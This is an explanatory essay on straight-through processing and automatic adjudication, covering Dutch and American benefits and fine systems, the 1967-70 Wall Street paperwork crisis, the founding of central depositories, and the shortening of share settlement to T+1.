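# Straight-through processing and automatic adjudication: how organisations came to make decisions with no person involved

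## What it means for an organisation to decide without a person

Straight-through processing means handling a transaction by machine from entry to completion, with no manual step. When the transaction is a claim or application that a person would otherwise have to judge, this is usually called automatic adjudication, and the system itself pays, denies, approves or stops it. Banks, lenders, insurers, benefits agencies and the authorities that fine motorists settle whole classes of cases this way.

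A Dutch speeding fine is a simple example. Before 1990, a police officer stopped the car and chose between a warning and a ticket. If the driver did not pay, the case went to a public prosecutor and possibly on to a court, and at each stage someone could ask why the driver was in a hurry. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the automated process that followed. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, and police clerks enter the data into a computer, which forwards them to a central collection agency. The agency's system then issues the fine. The fine for driving fifteen kilometres an hour over the limit is a fixed sum, whatever the circumstances. Most people pay, and an official considers the case only if the driver appeals.

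Clerks keyed in the data, so this fine was not straight-through in the strict sense. It was still a fully delegated decision, meaning one that takes effect without anyone considering the case. A clerk who types in a number plate handles the case without considering it, and the two are easy to confuse when an organisation reports how much of its work is "automated".

### From incoming data to the exception queue

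The sequence is much the same whether the result is a fine, a loan or a payment to a hospital. Data arrive from a form, a camera or another organisation's computer, and the system matches them to a particular person, policy or account. It then runs automatic tests, known in the trade as edits, which pass an item, reject it or send it to a person. Edits check, for example, whether the date is possible, whether the policy is in force and whether the same bill has come in before. A rule or a score then decides. A rule is an if/then statement that someone has drawn from a law or a contract, while a score is a number computed from the applicant's details, which the system compares with a cut-off. The decision takes effect when the money moves or the letter goes out. Items the system could not decide wait for staff in an exception queue. The "touchless" rate that organisations publish is roughly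 the share of items that never need staff.

Sometimes a single step, such as matching names, makes up nearly the whole decision. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), gives the example of American school lunches. A program compares the names of enrolled pupils with the names of families on certain public benefits and registers the children it finds for free or cheaper meals.

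Another of her examples shows what the exception queue misses. A medical provider bills Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, for twelve services, and state policy generally covers ten. The system pays for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances would justify the other two, though the provider can ask for a review afterwards. The case called for human judgment but never reached the queue, because no edit flagged it. The queue receives only cases the system fails to decide, so wrongly decided cases are processed in the same way as correct ones.

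The people who work the queue also have an odd job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating the routine work in industrial plants and leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions can enlarge the problems with human operators that automation was supposed to remove. There is a close parallel in office work, where Citron expects staff who think of themselves as data processors to lose the motivation to learn the rules and, in time, the skill to check the computer's answers. At the Dutch collection agency, the remaining work was already clerical. Staff verified addresses and dealt with payments that the computer could not process, and nobody made a legal assessment.

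### Advice, approval and full delegation

People use "automated decision" for three different arrangements. In one, the system advises and a person decides. The American "No Fly" programme officially worked this way in the 2000s. A computer compared travellers' names with a watch list, and an airline employee or federal official could decide whether to refer a match to the Terrorist Screening Center, whose staff then made their own assessment.

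In some cases, the system decides and a person formally approves. Dutch student grants worked this way by the early 1980s. Officers were still legally responsible for assessing each application, but Bovens and Zouridis report that in practice the officers "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's proposal.

In full delegation, no person reviews the case before the decision takes effect. Dutch student grants reached that stage in 1986 under a new Student Finance Act. Staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided and printed the decision, and a person reviewed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. The decision counts as fully delegated because an appeal comes afterwards, and only for those who make one. Citron would instead class such a system as "mixed", because it allows an appeal.

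The usual scale for these distinctions comes from marine engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The levels describe how a person and a computer divide "a single elemental decisive step", in the words of the original table's title. They do not cover a whole organisation with many steps and many people, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, criticise later researchers for applying the scale that broadly.

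In the condensed wording that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the arrangements fall roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | A person decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Formal approval |
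| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Formal approval if someone looks, otherwise full delegation |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Full delegation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Full delegation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Full delegation |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Full delegation |

The "person" here is the operator, so levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the organisation's own staff are told. The applicant may receive a letter at any of these levels. A trade article, *When Should You Automate a Business Decision?*, puts automated insurance claims processing at about level 8 or 9.

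Level 5 obscures the most variation, because it covers both an officer who reopens the file and works through it and one who just presses the button. Citron doubts that human approval differs much from full automation in practice. Her evidence is a group of benefits systems in Colorado, California and Texas, where eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's results but vast numbers of wrong decisions still went out. She blames automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of looking into the matter oneself. She cites experiments in which people relied on automated answers even when they suspected a malfunction.

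Colorado fits this explanation only in part. Workers there entered fictitious data to get round the system's errors, and officials issued 5,943 pages of workarounds. At least some of the staff saw that the results were wrong but could not change the rule.

Partial automation may even be worse than full automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) on Dutch agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly where an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete, because officials relied on the system even for the parts it did not cover.

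### From the official at the window to the designer of the system

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called public employees "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion over how a rule applies to each person. He argued that their choices, added together, are the policy that citizens actually get. At the old Dutch student grants office, for example, one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A girl might get less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. The same officials sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on.

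Bovens and Zouridis describe how officials gradually lost this discretion, apparently without anyone planning it. The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Printed decisions needed a template, and the template needed fixed categories. Those categories determined which facts the office had to collect, so the form became standard too. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials work through a computer that assesses the case. From about 1996, students' own electronic entries, together with income data from the tax authorities and personal data from municipalities, began to make the typists redundant as well. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, employees build, maintain and manage the system or answer questions and complaints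 about it, and none of them routinely handles individual cases.

The discretion passed to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who must decide what a vague term means, which definition of income to use and which databases to connect. In one case, the designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation of those rules.

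Automation makes decisions more consistent. An expert system takes no account of whether a student arrived by car, so two students in the same position get the same grant. But automation also makes decisions more rigid. Under the old traffic law, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing; under the new one, that was no longer possible. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses for such cases, and want agencies to publish their decision trees so that citizens can check them. They base their account on two Dutch agencies and limit it to what they call "decision-making factories", large offices that apply detailed if/then law to thousands of similar cases. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

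Citron examines the same shift in the United States and is more worried about the programmer. Programmers who turn a policy into code change it, usually without meaning to and without anyone noticing. They seldom know the policy area well. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, and a yes/no question is much easier to code than a weighing of several factors. Under the American food stamp programme, which helps poor households buy food, childless unemployed adults could receive benefits for only three months, subject to six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions, which in turn referred to others. A programmer in a hurry might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

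The result would be a new rule that had escaped both safeguards American law provides. An agency must normally publish a general rule and invite comment, and when it decides about an individual it must give that person notice and a chance of a hearing. But the public does not comment on decision tables, and a hearing is of little use to someone who cannot find out whether the computer got the facts or the law wrong. Citron proposes replacements for these safeguards, which she calls "technological due process", including notices that people can use and systematic quality control of the coded rules.

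### Wrong data, wrong rule, wrong case

Most of her evidence comes from Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers embedded more than nine hundred incorrect rules in the system, and it produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Incorrect rules are one of three sources of error, each of which needs a different repair. A correct rule can also become incorrect when the law changes and programmers are slow to update it.

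A sound rule can produce a wrong decision if it uses false data, such as an out-of-date income or a bad entry on a watch list. Checking the code will not reveal the error.

The remaining source of error is applying a correct rule to the wrong case. The Federal Parent Locator Service, which compares American databases to find parents who owe child support, pursued the wrong man for a debt of $206,000. The debt was real and the law on collecting it was clear, but he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office in California that he was not the debtor. A system can also treat a fact about one member of a family as a fact about the others. Colorado's system refused Medicaid to a child's relatives because the child was receiving it. Citron reasonably counts that as a miscoded rule, so the categories overlap somewhat.

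Any of these errors can lead to a false denial, which refuses someone who qualifies, or a false approval, which grants something to someone who does not. Colorado's system made both kinds of mistake. It denied Medicaid to pregnant women, against federal law, and gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. Unlike the women, the students had no reason to complain. The federal government, which had paid for the food stamps, pursued the state for more than $10 million in overpayments.

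### Why a faulty rule repeats

Clerks make mistakes too, probably more than programs do, but their mistakes are spread differently. Suppose an office decides 100,000 cases a year, and clerks have a 2 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, independent of the others. About 2,000 decisions will be wrong, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than a hundred. If a program instead decides every case by a single rule, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the programmer got the rule wrong, the expected number of errors is still 2,000. But there is a 98 per cent chance of no errors and a 2 per cent chance that every decision is wrong.

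In practice, a rule applies to part of a caseload, and the people it affects have something in common. According to a class action filed in 2007, California's benefits system cancelled Medicaid for more than five thousand people because they had not gone through an annual review that the law did not require of them. This is a systematic error, in which one fault in a rule, program or data feed makes many decisions wrong in the same way, a pattern that a clerk's occasional mistakes would not produce.

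Clerks in the same office may also decide alike, because they share a manual, a supervisor and often the same prejudices. The whole department could easily have assumed that girls need smaller grants. Still, an applicant refused by one clerk might do better with another, whereas reapplying to the same program with the same facts gives the same answer.

In principle the repair is as general as the fault, because a single correction puts every later case right. But someone able to act must first recognise the fault, and the time this takes is the detection lag. Even then, the correction may be slow. In May 2005 the *Denver Post* reported that Colorado's system was failing to recognise that women with breast or cervical cancer could keep their Medicaid. The state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

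## 1967 to 1976: the Wall Street paperwork crisis and central settlement

Settling a share trade takes far less judgment than deciding who may keep Medicaid. The buyer and seller have already agreed on a price and only need to exchange the shares for the money. Yet in 1967 American brokers still settled trades by hand, because shares were paper certificates that somebody had to carry from one owner to the next.

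### How a certificate travelled

Suppose a customer ordered 100 shares. Her broker bought them from another broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, but the certificate and the money were not due until four business days after the trade date (T+4). Clerks at the two firms first compared their records of the trade. The selling firm then had to find a certificate, which might be at its customer's home or at a bank as security for a loan. If it had only a certificate for 500 shares, it sent that to the transfer agent, usually a bank that kept the company's list of shareholders, to exchange for smaller ones.

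When the certificate reached the buying firm, more clerks checked the company, the number of shares and the form of the document before the firm paid. If the customer wanted the shares in her own name, the certificate went back to the transfer agent, which cancelled it and issued a new one. A separate registrar then checked the agent's work. Staff unpinned the broker's instructions from the certificate before this check and pinned them back on afterwards. *Securities Depositories Go Way Back*, a history of the institution that replaced this process, says as many as 100 people handled a certificate.

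The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, described this route in a study for Congress. One part of the study, *Management and Operational Deficiencies* (1971), explains that brokers kept one set of books in dollars and another that counted certificates. For every block of shares, the second set recorded who owned it and where it was. If the ownership and location entries did not balance, the firm had either made a clerical error or lost some shares, and it had to trace the certificates to find out which.

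A trade not settled on its due date is called a fail. Fails spread because a broker still waiting for a certificate could not deliver it to the next buyer.

### Why more trading broke the process

Members of the New York Stock Exchange traded 2.53 billion shares in 1967, a third more than in 1966, and 2.93 billion in 1968. From 1966 to 1968, volume grew by a little more than half, while the value of fails grew nearly fivefold. The SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971) puts fails at about $850 million at the end of 1966, and the exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971), a chronology prepared for Congress, gives $4.13 billion for December 1968.

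Part of the reason was that pension funds and mutual funds now owned more of the shares and did more of the trading, and their banks paid only when a certificate arrived. With small investors, brokers had usually kept the certificates in their own vaults or posted them out at leisure. A survey found that banks rejected 16 to 25 per cent of deliveries for the funds, mainly because the customer's instructions had not reached the bank. A clerk marked each rejected delivery "DK", for "don't know", and the certificate went back to the broker, who had to start again.

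The transfer agents fell behind too. William Jaenike, in *Big Shifts In Share Ownership Create A “Paperwork Blizzard”*, recalls that the president of the American Stock Exchange complained to Walter Wriston, the head of First National City Bank, that transfers were taking two weeks when the exchange's rules allowed two days. Wriston did not believe it and invited him to inspect the bank's transfer department, where they found that transfers were taking three weeks.

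In the summer of 1968, only 65 per cent of trades on the New York Stock Exchange settled on the due date, according to a survey by the consultants Arthur D. Little, reported by the SEC. For over-the-counter trades, which dealers made directly with each other, the figure was 20 per cent, and it took 78 days for 99 per cent of them to settle.

The markets tried to slow down the flow of new trades:

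| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 8 August 1967 | The New York Stock Exchange cuts trading by 90 minutes on nine consecutive business days |
| 22 January 1968 | All markets trade only four hours a day, until March |
| 9 February 1968 | Settlement moves from T+4 to T+5 |
| 12 June 1968 | The markets begin closing on Wednesdays |
| 2 January 1969 | Five-day trading returns, at four hours a day |
| 4 May 1970 | Normal hours return |

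Jaenike, who worked at the American Stock Exchange at the time, later said that the closures merely pushed the volume into the remaining hours. *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, published by DTCC, the company that now runs American share settlement, repeats his view. The exchange's monthly figures do not really support this. Average volume per trading day was about 14 million shares both in April and May 1968 and from July to December, so a four-day week had roughly a fifth less trading. The shorter hours that January had also coincided with a drop of about a quarter in daily volume, although Time's *Wall Street Speeding It Up* (1968) partly attributed the drop to nervous investors. The Wednesday closures gave clerks more time, but not enough to prevent fails from rising to their December peak after a dip in late summer.

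### Lost shares and failed firms

Firms that did not know which certificates they held were easy to steal from. Estimates of the losses range from $100 million, the amount reported to the New York police between 1967 and 1970, to more than $400 million in national crime records. According to the police, brokerage employees did most of the stealing, and organised crime turned the certificates into cash, often by pledging them for bank loans. Thieves also took $71 million of securities from the post at Kennedy Airport.

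Most of the brokerages that collapsed did so after the rush was over. In 1969 and 1970, 129 member organisations of the New York Stock Exchange closed, merged or were taken over. The SEC attributes the delay to unresolved errors. Staff were already working overtime on current trades, so many firms put their errors aside until business was quieter. By then, the errors were hard to trace. A firm that had sent a customer's certificate to the wrong place two years earlier would probably have to buy another at the market price.

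These bills arrived just as commissions were falling. Losses from errors and bad debts rose from about 4 per cent of members' income before partners' pay and taxes in 1967 to almost 19 per cent in 1969. Two firms, Blair and Dempsey-Tegeler, each owed shares they could not find, worth twice the firm's net worth. The exchange's president, Robert Haack, told the SEC that paperwork and record-keeping problems at five members accounted for more than 90 per cent of the expected cost of winding up those five and five others.

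The exchange was slow to see how serious the problem was. It did not require monthly reports of fails until April 1968, eight months after it first shortened trading hours. The SEC (1971) faulted it for not detecting its members' troubles in time, but accepted that events had surprised everyone.

### Why the back offices were so weak

The New York Stock Exchange blamed the crisis on a "sudden and unexpected upsurge" in trading combined with antiquated methods. It also described a "management gap". The industry had been depressed from the late 1920s to the mid-1950s, and some older managers had trained no successors. The Exchange stressed that most fails involved over-the-counter shares, where it had no direct authority, and that well-run firms suffered from having to deal with badly run ones.

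The SEC thought firms had brought much of this on themselves by putting their money into selling. They promoted good salesmen to run branches and opened more branches than their clerks could support. The exchange's members had 3,521 offices in 1965 and 4,278 in 1968. Goodbody, a large firm that Merrill Lynch had to rescue in 1970, went from 74 offices to 99. An exchange official agreed with the SEC, telling brokerage accountants in October 1970 that top management at many firms was "completely sales oriented" and had not listened to them.

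I find the SEC's explanation more convincing for the years before the crisis than for the crisis itself.

The SEC study's table of members' expenses shows that spending on clerical and administrative staff rose by 87 per cent between 1966 and 1968, and salespeople's pay by 86 per cent. Firms paid for more clerks once the backlog existed, but those hired during the rush probably made many errors themselves. The SEC also had an interest in the matter, since the study asked Congress to give the agency more power.

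Both accounts agree that hasty computerisation made things worse. The SEC found that firms had moved their records onto computers without keeping the old records until the new system was shown to work. The exchange was right that a careful firm could not protect itself alone, because even a firm with perfect records could fail to deliver if the certificate it needed was held up at someone else's office.

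### Leaving the certificate in the vault

The remedy, in use in Germany since Bismarck's time, was a single depository that held everyone's certificates in a vault so that nobody had to carry them about. This is called immobilisation. When one member sells to another, the depository subtracts the shares from the seller's account and adds them to the buyer's, which is called book entry. The certificate stays in the vault, registered in the name of the depository's nominee.

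In mid-1961 the New York Stock Exchange and three banks tried the method with 15 securities and 31 firms. By early 1962 they had delivered 14 million shares without moving a certificate. The technique worked, but state commercial codes first had to recognise a book entry as a valid transfer of ownership, and the last state did not amend its code until 1970.

In November 1967 the exchange dropped another computer project and moved its staff and money to the Central Certificate Service (CCS), a permanent version of the pilot. Jaenike recalls in DTCC's history that CCS crashed at its first launch. The exchange started again more slowly on 21 June 1968, with four companies' shares, and added others in alphabetical order. In February 1969 Haack told Congress that CCS would be fully operational within weeks. The exchange later corrected his statement, saying that CCS did not cover the whole alphabet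 until August 1969 and did not play a major role until 1970.

By the end of August 1969, fails had already fallen by two-thirds from their peak, to $1.40 billion, so CCS can have done little to end the crisis. Trading had slowed, clerks had caught up, and the exchange had started to penalise old fails. From late 1968, for example, a firm still waiting for a stock 30 days after the due date had to buy it elsewhere.

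February 1971 was a better test of CCS because the exchange averaged 45,700 trades a day, about as many as in December 1968. Fails were $1.80 billion, less than half the December 1968 figure. The new penalties and better-trained clerks must account for some of the difference, but by then CCS was also making a large share of deliveries between brokers.

The New York Stock Exchange reported that more than 75 per cent of eligible deliveries between its members went by book entry. An industry study of January 1971 counted all movements of eligible securities in New York City and found that only 21.8 per cent went through the Central Certificate Service (CCS). The largest block outside CCS, 34.5 per cent, was deliveries involving individuals, which the study predicted would stay on paper. It estimated that a wider depository, with the New York banks as full members, could take over a further 26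 per cent. Those banks held shares for pension funds and other institutions, but CCS had begun as a service for brokers, so a broker selling to a pension fund often still had to take a certificate out of the vault.

### A number for every security and a depository for every user

Some in the industry wanted to keep certificates in circulation but print them on punch cards so that machines could read them. However, the engraving that protected certificates against forgery crushed the cards' fibres and made the cards buckle slightly. According to DTCC, when testers put them through a reader that could handle 3,000 cards a minute, the cards flew across the room.

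Automated processing also required a way to identify each security. Many issuers had similar names, and clerks regularly delivered the wrong shares. In 1964 the American Bankers Association set up the Committee on Uniform Security Identification Procedures, or CUSIP, to give each issue a unique number. For years hardly anyone used the numbers because, as Jaenike explains, the firm sending a delivery had to add the number, but the firm receiving it got the benefit. Standard & Poor's, which published the directory of numbers, was losing money and threatened to stop. The exchanges and other industry bodies then made the numbers compulsory for deliveries from April 1972.

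The Banking and Securities Industry Committee, which the heads of the main markets and three large New York banks formed in 1970, pushed this through. Jaenike worked on its staff and later ran the depository it created, so he is not a neutral source, but his account of the bargaining is specific. He says the banks would not deposit their securities in an institution unless they had a say in running it, so the committee took CCS away from the exchange and gave it to its users.

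State laws had to change again. Many states required insurers and funds to keep their securities physically within the state, and Wyoming specified a strong iron box. By the end of 1973, 31 states had amended their commercial codes to let someone other than an exchange own a depository. CCS became the Depository Trust Company (DTC) on 11 May 1973, with a New York trust company charter and membership of the Federal Reserve. In October 1975 the exchange sold about 39 per cent of the stock, offering banks shares in proportion to their use of DTC. A year later brokers could buy shares directly. DTC paid no dividends and returned surpluses to its users, which made it easier for rivals to trust the same set of records.

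The order of events suggests that none of these pieces would have been enough alone. The pilot had shown in 1961 that certificates could stay in one place, and CCS had provided a shared record in 1968, yet in early 1971 most deliveries were still on paper, partly because the banks were not yet full members. CUSIP numbers existed for years before anyone had to use them. Full automation needed securities that no longer had to be physically moved, a number that every computer recognised, and a single record that buyers and sellers both accepted. Common ownership persuaded the banks to accept that record.

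Congress had considered replacing the private clearing houses and depositories with a federal corporation. The Securities Acts Amendments of June 1975 kept them private, but made the SEC their main regulator and directed it to build a national system for clearing and settlement. Until then, the SEC had overseen brokers and exchanges but had no clear authority over transfer agents or independent depositories.

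### Settling only the difference

Book entry makes each delivery cheap. Netting makes most deliveries unnecessary. Suppose that on one day firm A sells 100 shares of a company to B, B sells 80 to C, and C sells 50 to A. Settled one by one, these trades require deliveries of 230 shares. A clearing corporation instead subtracts each firm's sales from its purchases:

| Firm | Bought | Sold | Net result |
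|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | Delivers 50 |
| B | 100 | 80 | Receives 20 |
| C | 80 | 50 | Receives 30 |

Every purchase is somebody else's sale, so net deliveries always equal net receipts. After netting, A delivers 50 shares, 20 to B and 30 to C, and 78 per cent of the movement disappears.

In the 1960s, New York's clearing houses already netted each day's trades, using "balance orders" that instructed firms to deliver shares directly to each other. If firm A failed to deliver 20 shares to firm B and 30 to firm C, those debts stayed separate from the next day's trades. Under continuous net settlement, firms deliver to and receive from the clearing corporation, which adds any unsettled balance to the next day's trades. If A owes 50 shares and the next day buys 60 from a fourth firm, D, it is due to receive 10 shares overall. D delivers 60 to the clearing corporation, which passes 20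 to B, 30 to C and 10 to A. This settles A's failed delivery without A having to find a certificate.

A study by the National Association of Securities Dealers, which oversaw the over-the-counter market, found that balance orders cut the movement of securities by about 25 per cent, while continuous net settlement cut it by about 50 per cent. The Pacific Coast exchange was already using the continuous method. The clearing corporations of the two New York exchanges and the dealers' association also adopted it, and they combined to form the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). *Securities Depositories Go Way Back* dates the merger to 1977.

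DTC and NSCC now both belong to DTCC. DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) gives a netting rate of 98.65 per cent for April 2026. The rate is far higher than in the example because large firms buy and sell the same shares many times a day, and most of those trades cancel out. NSCC still had a fail rate of 2.14 per cent that month.

Book entry did not make settlement straight-through at once either. In the early 1970s brokers copied their instructions to CCS onto its forms, usually by hand, thousands of times a day, and CCS staff corrected the resulting mistakes. DTC tried out terminals in its members' offices in 1974 and direct links between computers in 1979. By 1980 these had eliminated more than 90,000 paper transactions a day, but the markets still kept the extra day for settlement that they had introduced as an emergency measure in February 1968.

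## 1989 to 2027: settlement shortened from five days to one

The extra day that the markets added in February 1968 stayed for 27 years. The eventual case for a shorter cycle was based more on the risk of something going wrong before a trade settled than on paperwork.

Suppose a broker buys $10 million of shares on Monday and goes bankrupt on Thursday. Under T+5, the broker has not yet paid, and because NSCC guarantees the trade, it must pay the seller and resell the shares. If the price has fallen by 4 per cent since Monday, NSCC loses $400,000. It collects deposits from its members to cover such losses. A shorter cycle gives the price less time to move. It also leaves fewer trades open at once, as the SEC (2022) pointed out when it proposed T+1. If trading is steady, moving from T+5 to T+1 cuts the trades unsettled at any time from about five days' worth to one.

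After the stock market crash of 1987, the Group of Thirty, a body of bankers and economists, recommended settling trades within three business days (T+3). An American task force made the same recommendation in 1992, on the principle that "time equals risk". It also expected a shorter cycle to reveal problems before they spread. The SEC adopted a T+3 rule in 1993, and it took effect in June 1995.

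A shorter cycle also left staff less time to repair faulty trades. William Dentzer, who then ran DTC, favoured T+3 but, according to DTCC, wondered whether brokers' staff could manage it. The SEC official Larry Bergmann recalled in a speech to investment advisers, *ICAA STP/T+1 Conference* (2002), that some firms had expected T+3 to put them out of business, while others doubted that small investors would pay within three days. He said the change went more smoothly than most people had expected.

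### The T+1 plan that became straight-through processing

In 2000 the industry proposed going directly from T+3 to T+1. The Securities Industry Association's *SIA T+1 Business Case* (2000) argued that this would greatly reduce risk and keep American markets competitive. The plan called for $8 billion of investment and was expected to save $2.7 billion a year and cut exposure by 67 per cent, roughly in line with removing two days out of three. The main difficulty was institutional trades, because managers, brokers and banks had to send details back and forth before a trade could settle. T+1 left little time for that, so the plan depended on straight-through processing.

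The original target for T+1 was 2002, which then slipped to June 2004. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the association postponed it again, to June 2005, as Investment Executive's *SIA delays target date for T+1* reported. In July 2002 the association dropped the target date. Finextra's *SIA postpones T+1, introduces new STP programme* mentions shrinking technology budgets and changed priorities since the attacks. The association had pursued automation as a way to reach T+1 but now made it the goal, and its chairman said that firms needed better straight-through processing before they could even evaluate T+1.

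Two months later, Bergmann predicted that with straight-through processing "fewer fails will occur". He also worried, correctly, that the project would lose momentum without a T+1 deadline. In 2011, institutions using one large matching service affirmed (agreed, directly or through an agent, that the details were correct) only 45 per cent of their trades on the trade date. Ten years later the figure was about 68 per cent.

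The move to T+2 in September 2017 required little new automation. A 2012 Boston Consulting Group study for DTCC had found that firms could achieve it by doing the existing steps faster, whereas T+1 would need near-real-time processing. The market turmoil of March 2020 and the surge in "meme" stocks in January 2021 then revived interest in T+1. NSCC asks for larger deposits when prices are volatile, and a shorter cycle would reduce those deposits.

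When the SEC (2023) adopted T+1, it also required brokers to have either written agreements with their institutional customers or procedures designed to get the details of each trade agreed by the end of the trade date. Shares, corporate bonds and municipal bonds moved to T+1 on 28 May 2024, according to DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024).

### One trade from order to settlement

Suppose an investment manager buys 10,000 shares at 2 pm on behalf of three pension funds. The broker executes the order as a single block and reports the price. The manager then tells the broker how to divide the shares, perhaps 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000. The industry recommends completing this step, called allocation, by 7 pm New York time.

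The broker then sends a confirmation for each fund, stating the security, quantity, price, commission and net amount due. The manager or its agent, often the custodian bank that holds the fund's securities, compares the confirmation with its own record and affirms it by DTC's 9 pm cut-off. The affirmed trade then goes to DTC. A-Team Insight's *New DTCC Report Recommends Best Practices to Achieve T+1 Settlement Success* says that clearing agents also check that the parties have the securities and credit they need. On the next business day, DTC transfers the shares to the buyer by book entry, and the seller receives the money.

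Central matching combines several of these steps. The broker and the manager each send their version of the trade to a platform such as DTCC's CTM, which compares the two. If the manager has signed up for automatic affirmation, a match counts as an affirmation and the trade goes to DTC without anyone looking at it.

The trade also needs delivery details. Standing settlement instructions store these details, recording which bank holds a fund's securities, under what account number and at which depository, so that no one has to supply them for every trade. According to DTCC's *Central Matching Service Provider ("CMSP") Annual Report*, which covers 2025, the company's ALERT database holds more than 17 million instructions and automatically completed about 89 per cent of managers' allocations. Custodian banks and other original sources maintain nearly 60 per cent of the instructions, which saves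 managers from copying them.

People can still step in at several points in this process. In 2022 the SEC noted that some firms were sending trade details by fax, email or Excel file. Many managers and custodians still affirm trades by hand. When two versions of a trade differ, someone has to find out why, and DTCC recently added a chat function to CTM so the two firms' staff can discuss it. A prime broker, which holds a hedge fund's securities and lends to it, can withdraw its affirmation if the fund does not put up enough collateral.

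Under T+2, staff could work on these problems until 11.30 the next morning. DTCC's *T+1 Affirmation Report* calculated that T+1 would leave them about five hours.

### Two records of the same trade

Matching works because the buyer and seller keep separate records and have opposite interests. If the broker records $51.10 a share and the manager records $50.10, the three pension funds would overpay by $10,000 at the broker's price, so the manager has good reason to object. The computer can flag the trade by comparing the two prices, without determining which is right. Both sides are supposed to agree on the details that evening, so the error normally shows up within a day. Colorado's benefits system had no independent second record of what each applicant should receive, and its incorrect rules produced wrong decisions for years.

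However, firms can set their systems to ignore small differences, such as a penny or less than 0.01 per cent of the value, which on a $10 million trade is up to $1,000. The check also misses any error that both records share. If the manager orders the wrong company's shares and the broker buys them, the records agree and the trade settles. The broker takes the fund's delivery details from a shared database, so a wrong account number there could misdirect every trade for that fund until someone corrects it.

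A person who affirms a trade by hand may not have compared the records either. In its 2022 proposal, the SEC asked whether investment advisers checked a confirmation against their own records before affirming it. An adviser who skips that check only presses a button, as the Dutch student grant officers did.

### Earlier affirmation, but no fewer fails

DTCC publishes these figures for the period just before T+1 and for April 2026:

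| Measure | May 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trades affirmed by 9 pm on the trade date | 88.39% | 94.80% |
| Fails in NSCC's netting system | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| Fails in other deliveries at DTC | 2.83% | 3.01% |

Most of the improvement in affirmation came while firms were preparing for the deadline. DTCC reported that 69 per cent of trades were affirmed by the 9 pm cut-off in December 2023 and 73 per cent in January 2024. On 29 May, the day after the change, the share was 94.55 per cent.

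This measures punctuality more than automation. A trade that a clerk affirms at 8.55 pm counts the same as one that a computer affirms at 4.05 pm. In 2025, about 89 per cent of trades affirmed by hand met the cut-off, so some of the gain must have come from staff doing the same job sooner.

In a survey cited by Mandl and Prentice (2024) in *Wall Street trade failure rate rise in third day of faster settlement*, firms predicted an average rise in fails from 2.9 to 4.1 per cent. No such rise lasted. FTF News reported that DTCC's fail rate rose from 1.86 to 2.7 per cent between 29 and 30 May 2024, but that one-day change was several times larger than the difference between May 2024 and April 2026.

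It is unclear whether fails have risen or fallen for deliveries outside NSCC's netting. DTCC's current page gives a rate of 2.83 per cent for May 2024, but at the time DTCC (2024) put the May average at 3.24 per cent. Fails have gone down slightly if the 3.24 per cent figure is used.

Other evidence also points to little change. Finadium's *OSC publishes findings on post-T+1 settlement fails* reports that Ontario's securities regulator found no significant change in the proportion of securities with fails. In *What we're learning along the way*, the payments network Swift put the worldwide rate of late settlement at 2.49 per cent before the American move and 2.58 per cent a year later. The SEC had also found no marked change after the move from T+3 to T+2.

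More automation did not bring the fewer fails that Bergmann predicted, probably in part because the trades firms now affirm in the evening are largely ones they used to affirm the next morning, and those usually settled on time anyway. In 2011, institutions already affirmed 90 per cent of trades by the end of the day after the trade, two days before settlement. DTCC based its 90 per cent target for T+1 on the share of trades firms were already affirming by the old deadline.

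Affirmation also cannot supply missing shares. European Union law, as quoted in Euromoney's *Settlement failures*, defines a fail as a lack of securities or cash on the due date, whatever the underlying cause. The seller may be waiting for shares from another trade, or may have lent them to someone who has not returned them. Such a trade will fail even if both parties agree on every detail. Incorrect delivery details also cause fails, and better data should help prevent these. DTCC mentions trades in which the two sides name different depositories.

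American rules also give sellers some time to correct a failed delivery. If a broker fails to deliver after a short sale, in which the seller does not own the shares, it must buy or borrow them by the start of trading on the next settlement day. After an ordinary sale, or a sale by a dealer that continuously quotes prices, it has until the third settlement day.

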